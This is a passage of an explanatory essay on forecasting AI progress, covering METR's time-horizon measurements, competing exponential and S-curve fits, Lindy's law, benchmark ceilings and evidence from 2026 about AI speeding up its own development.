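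If the gain Acemoglu forecasts arrived evenly over the decade, AI would have raised American productivity by less than 0.2 percent by late 2026. Productivity has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1947, so this would equal about a month of ordinary growth, which is too little to detect in the national statistics. A boost of 1 or 2 percentage points a year would be much easier to see.

But even several more years of ordinary growth would be weak evidence against an economic explosion in the 2030s, because growth in Nordhaus's own simulation looks normal for decades before the explosion.

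Software should show the effects of AI earlier than most industries, because programmers adopted it quickly and don't have to wait for factories. Even in software, bottlenecks can keep output from rising as much as coding speed. If writing code is 40 percent of the work behind a release, and AI makes it three times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, releases would rise by about 36 percent. Even if writing code took no time at all, they would rise by about 67 percent, because people would still have to decide what to build and then review and test the code.

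AI can increasingly do some of that work too, and if it does, releases should start to catch up with coding. The new software would still need users, and AI does not give people more time to try it.

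## Measurements of AI capability

Tests can reveal a change in AI long before national statistics do, because researchers can test a system as soon as it exists. The best-known series of such measurements comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. The series goes back only to 2019, but people have already fitted an exponential, an S-curve and faster-than-exponential curves to it.

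### How METR computes a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that the system completes with a given success rate, usually 50 percent. The system usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for two hours.

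METR times professionals on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Successes in one hour and four hours, for example, give a human time of two hours. The current set has 228 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable times for 29 percent of these tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

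Each AI system then attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t the time the task takes a human, h the horizon and β a constant that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β is 1, the system succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20 percent of the time on tasks four times as long.

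Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In January 2026 METR reported three doubling times, each from a line with a different start date.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

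Exponential growth would give roughly the same doubling time in every row. The shorter recent times could mean that growth is hyperbolic, or that one exponential gave way to a steeper one in 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning model that year, which was trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several other measures of AI sped up at about the same time.

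GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes. By August 2025, GPT-5 reached about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons, and the original chart ends there.

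In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

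### An S-curve fitted to the same data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 15 leading models up to November 2025 and fitted

h = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the horizon, d the release date, γ the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ constants that set the steepness and position of the curve. They found that the curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

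The typical error of this curve was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair. They minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises the error in its logarithm. A 20 percent error is 36 minutes for a three-hour horizon and less than one minute for a four-minute horizon. These two errors count equally on METR's logarithmic scale, but when squared in minutes, the larger counts about 2,000 times as much. The position of the S-curve therefore depends almost entirely on the few models from 2025.

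They also offered a theory of why growth might stop. It separates a model's base ability, which comes mostly from more data and larger models, from its reasoning ability:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, b is base ability and r is reasoning ability, which is zero for models without reasoning training. Both b and r follow S-curves. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Because the two abilities multiply each other, rapid gains in reasoning can keep the total growing after base ability has levelled off. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing until the last one levels off.

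Ge and colleagues' account resembles Kurzweil's picture of one technology taking over from another, except that they assume no successor to reasoning. They leave it to others to judge whether a breakthrough of the same size is likely. Their stated aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to establish a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible.

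### What later models did to the curve

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The leading models released closest to June 2025, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, had time horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so an inflection point in that month would imply a ceiling of about three and a half hours.

In December 2025, METR had already reported a higher horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models. The confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours, so this result alone could not rule out the ceiling. The 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was much harder to reconcile with the ceiling. METR had changed its tasks by then, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent, but raising the ceiling by the same proportion still gives less than half of 12 hours.

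The model with separate base and reasoning abilities did no better. It predicts nearly the same horizons as METR's exponential until July 2026, then a plateau. Doubling every seven months from 173 minutes in November 2025 would give a horizon of about six hours by July, but Claude Mythos Preview was already far past that in May.

But the seven-month exponential was also too low. On the same set of tasks, the leading horizon rose 3.4-fold in the six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, whereas doubling every seven months would have given a 1.8-fold rise. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher wrote that forecasts for 2026 made on 14 January already looked much too conservative for software engineering, ten months before they were due. Ge and colleagues were right that forecasts from this data are fragile, but the exponential failed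 because it underestimated growth.

### How long a trend should be expected to last

The writer Scott Alexander replied in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, or sigmoid, but argues that this doesn't show when growth will slow. For example, official forecasters kept predicting that yearly growth in solar power was about to level off, and the United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates would stabilise. He therefore argues that critics who expect AI to level off soon should say what will cause it, such as a limit on building data centres.

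For someone who has no idea what drives a trend, Alexander proposes a default known as Lindy's law: expect the trend to last about as long again as it has lasted already. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, so the trend was seven years old. Suppose a person comes across it at a random moment in its life. It will end within two more years only if its whole life is shorter than nine years, which means that more than 7/9 of that life is already over. The chance of this is 2/9, or 22 percent. In general, a trend of age a ends within the next t years with probability

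t / (a + t)

The chance reaches one half when t equals a, so the median forecast is seven more years. (Alexander says "on average", but under this formula the average remaining life is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long.)

The result depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander also mentions 2017, which would make the trend nine years old and lower the chance to 18 percent. But he says the count should start from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's doubling times suggest a change in 2024. A two-year-old trend has a 50 percent chance of ending within two more years. The rule also doesn't predict the direction of the next change, and the change in 2024 was an acceleration.

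The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to write about a trend once it has become remarkable. Von Foerster's population equation shows how badly the rule can fail. By 1960 the equation had fitted nearly two thousand years of estimates, so the rule would have given it less than a 1 percent chance of failing within 15 years. Population growth fell below the equation's rate in the mid-1970s. Birth rates would have been a better guide than the age of the trend. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better than using the rule, but says that many critics who expect a plateau offer neither a model of AI progress nor a reason to reject the default.

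A forecast in *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, attributes the recent pace of growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct results. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of spending on computing, because spending on it can then grow only about as fast as the total budget. The same forecast has a median of three years until AGI, so a transformationalist can also expect growth to slow soon.

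### Four curves through the same points

The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* quantifies the problem of choosing a curve. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together, as if the tasks were exam questions, and then tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means that horizons grow exponentially. All four shapes fit about equally well. The table gives the mean forecast of when the 50 percent horizon will reach one month and 125 years.

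| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months. The quadratic curve brings the 125-year date forward by more than two and a half years, and the S-curve almost never reaches even one month. The reanalysis also includes a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, as von Foerster's does. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about when such a singularity would occur.

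A METR researcher answered that the straight line or a slightly faster curve would fit the measurements from 2019 onwards better. When the author refitted the curves to all the data, they still fitted about equally well. The forecasts therefore depend mostly on what the forecaster believed before looking at the data. In this respect, a weak skeptic and a transformationalist who argue over METR's chart are in the same position as Modis and Kurzweil were with the milestones. However, the data are far better, and the disagreement should take only a few years to resolve.

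### Few long tasks and a narrow range of work

The measurements are least certain at the task lengths that matter most. According to *How to game the METR plot*, leading models spent most of 2025 with time horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of the tasks came from cybersecurity contests and machine learning, which AI companies were training their models to do anyway. METR later increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of the 31.

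Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the level of METR's time horizons much more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

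A more basic objection, which also applies to chess ratings, is that the exponential comes partly from the unit of measurement. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* noted that o3 solved about 66 percent of the tasks, GPT-5 70 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 75 percent. This gain of nine percentage points corresponded to a threefold increase in the horizon. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, explained that task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and that scores rise at a roughly steady rate.

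The time a task takes humans at least has a practical meaning, but increasing it by the same factor does not always make the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their correction makes the recent acceleration look larger, if anything, because the leading models passed through the easy range in 2023 and 2024 and have since moved faster through the hard one.

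METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult, because they are self-contained and have clear instructions and answers that a program can score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed 46 percent of the tasks in its own researchers' work that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks should do much better. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November, estimates that the horizon for 80 percent success on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times as high.

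Its argument is that of a weak skeptic. It accepts that horizons on the benchmark have grown exponentially but denies that forecasters can extend this trend to real work. On real work, it finds that the horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October. OpenAI's figures at lower success rates give the transformationalist more support. In March, OpenAI's agents completed only 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long, so the horizon at this success rate more than doubled in seven months. Performance on real work may be years behind the benchmark but improving at a similar rate, at least for tasks where people can tolerate frequent failures.

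### What the results of 2026 test

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI on real freelance projects. It measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. QbitAI reported that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026.

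These gains are large, but they don't show which curve AI follows, because both scores are capped at 100 percent. The Remote Labor Index can't rise sixteenfold again. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 will now form an S-curve however AI develops, because the test has no unsolved problems left. A skeptic who cites levelling benchmark scores has to show that they reflect a limit of the models rather than of the tests.

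Open problems have no such ceiling. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. According to *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It is hard to estimate how long a person would take to complete a task that no person had ever completed.

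These results count most against skeptics who predicted that performance would soon stop improving. An S-curve with a ceiling of a few hours is no longer credible, though one with a ceiling a thousand times higher fits all the measurements so far. The weak skeptic could therefore still be right that there is a limit, but that belief is now little help in predicting the next few years.

Boden's practical doubts are also less convincing now. She thought human-level AI would require a complete theory of human psychology, but these systems have surpassed human results in mathematics without one. They are still below human level in other work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A new model can also improve much more on some tasks than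 on others. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* singles out the model's gain on the Remote Labor Index as unusually large, while its score on a benchmark of legal work rose only from 6.4 to 7.2 percent.

The correctness of Claude's proof does not refute Searle's argument, because Searle allowed the man in the Chinese room to give perfect answers. Lean accepts a proof by checking symbols against formal rules, and few people would say that Lean understands prime numbers. The proof's correctness also does not show whether Claude understands them.

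In early 2026, even forecasts of AI capability a few months ahead were far too low. Skeptics can cite these errors as a reason to distrust forecasting, but the errors don't justify expecting little from AI.

For transformationalists, the most relevant evidence is about AI's contribution to its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with unusual access to the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reported that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that by October 2026 most of the acceleration was due to AI. One would expect this if AI were beginning to supply the research effort that economists' growth equations require. A single rise in the growth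 rate does not yet establish an intelligence explosion, since it could also be the start of a faster but steady exponential. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the finding.

The case for the weak transformationalist is therefore stronger than it was a year earlier, since some of the conditions Bostrom attached to his forecast look more likely to hold. But no test score could establish the strong transformationalist's claim of inevitability, and developers' behaviour in 2026 gives some reason to doubt it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.
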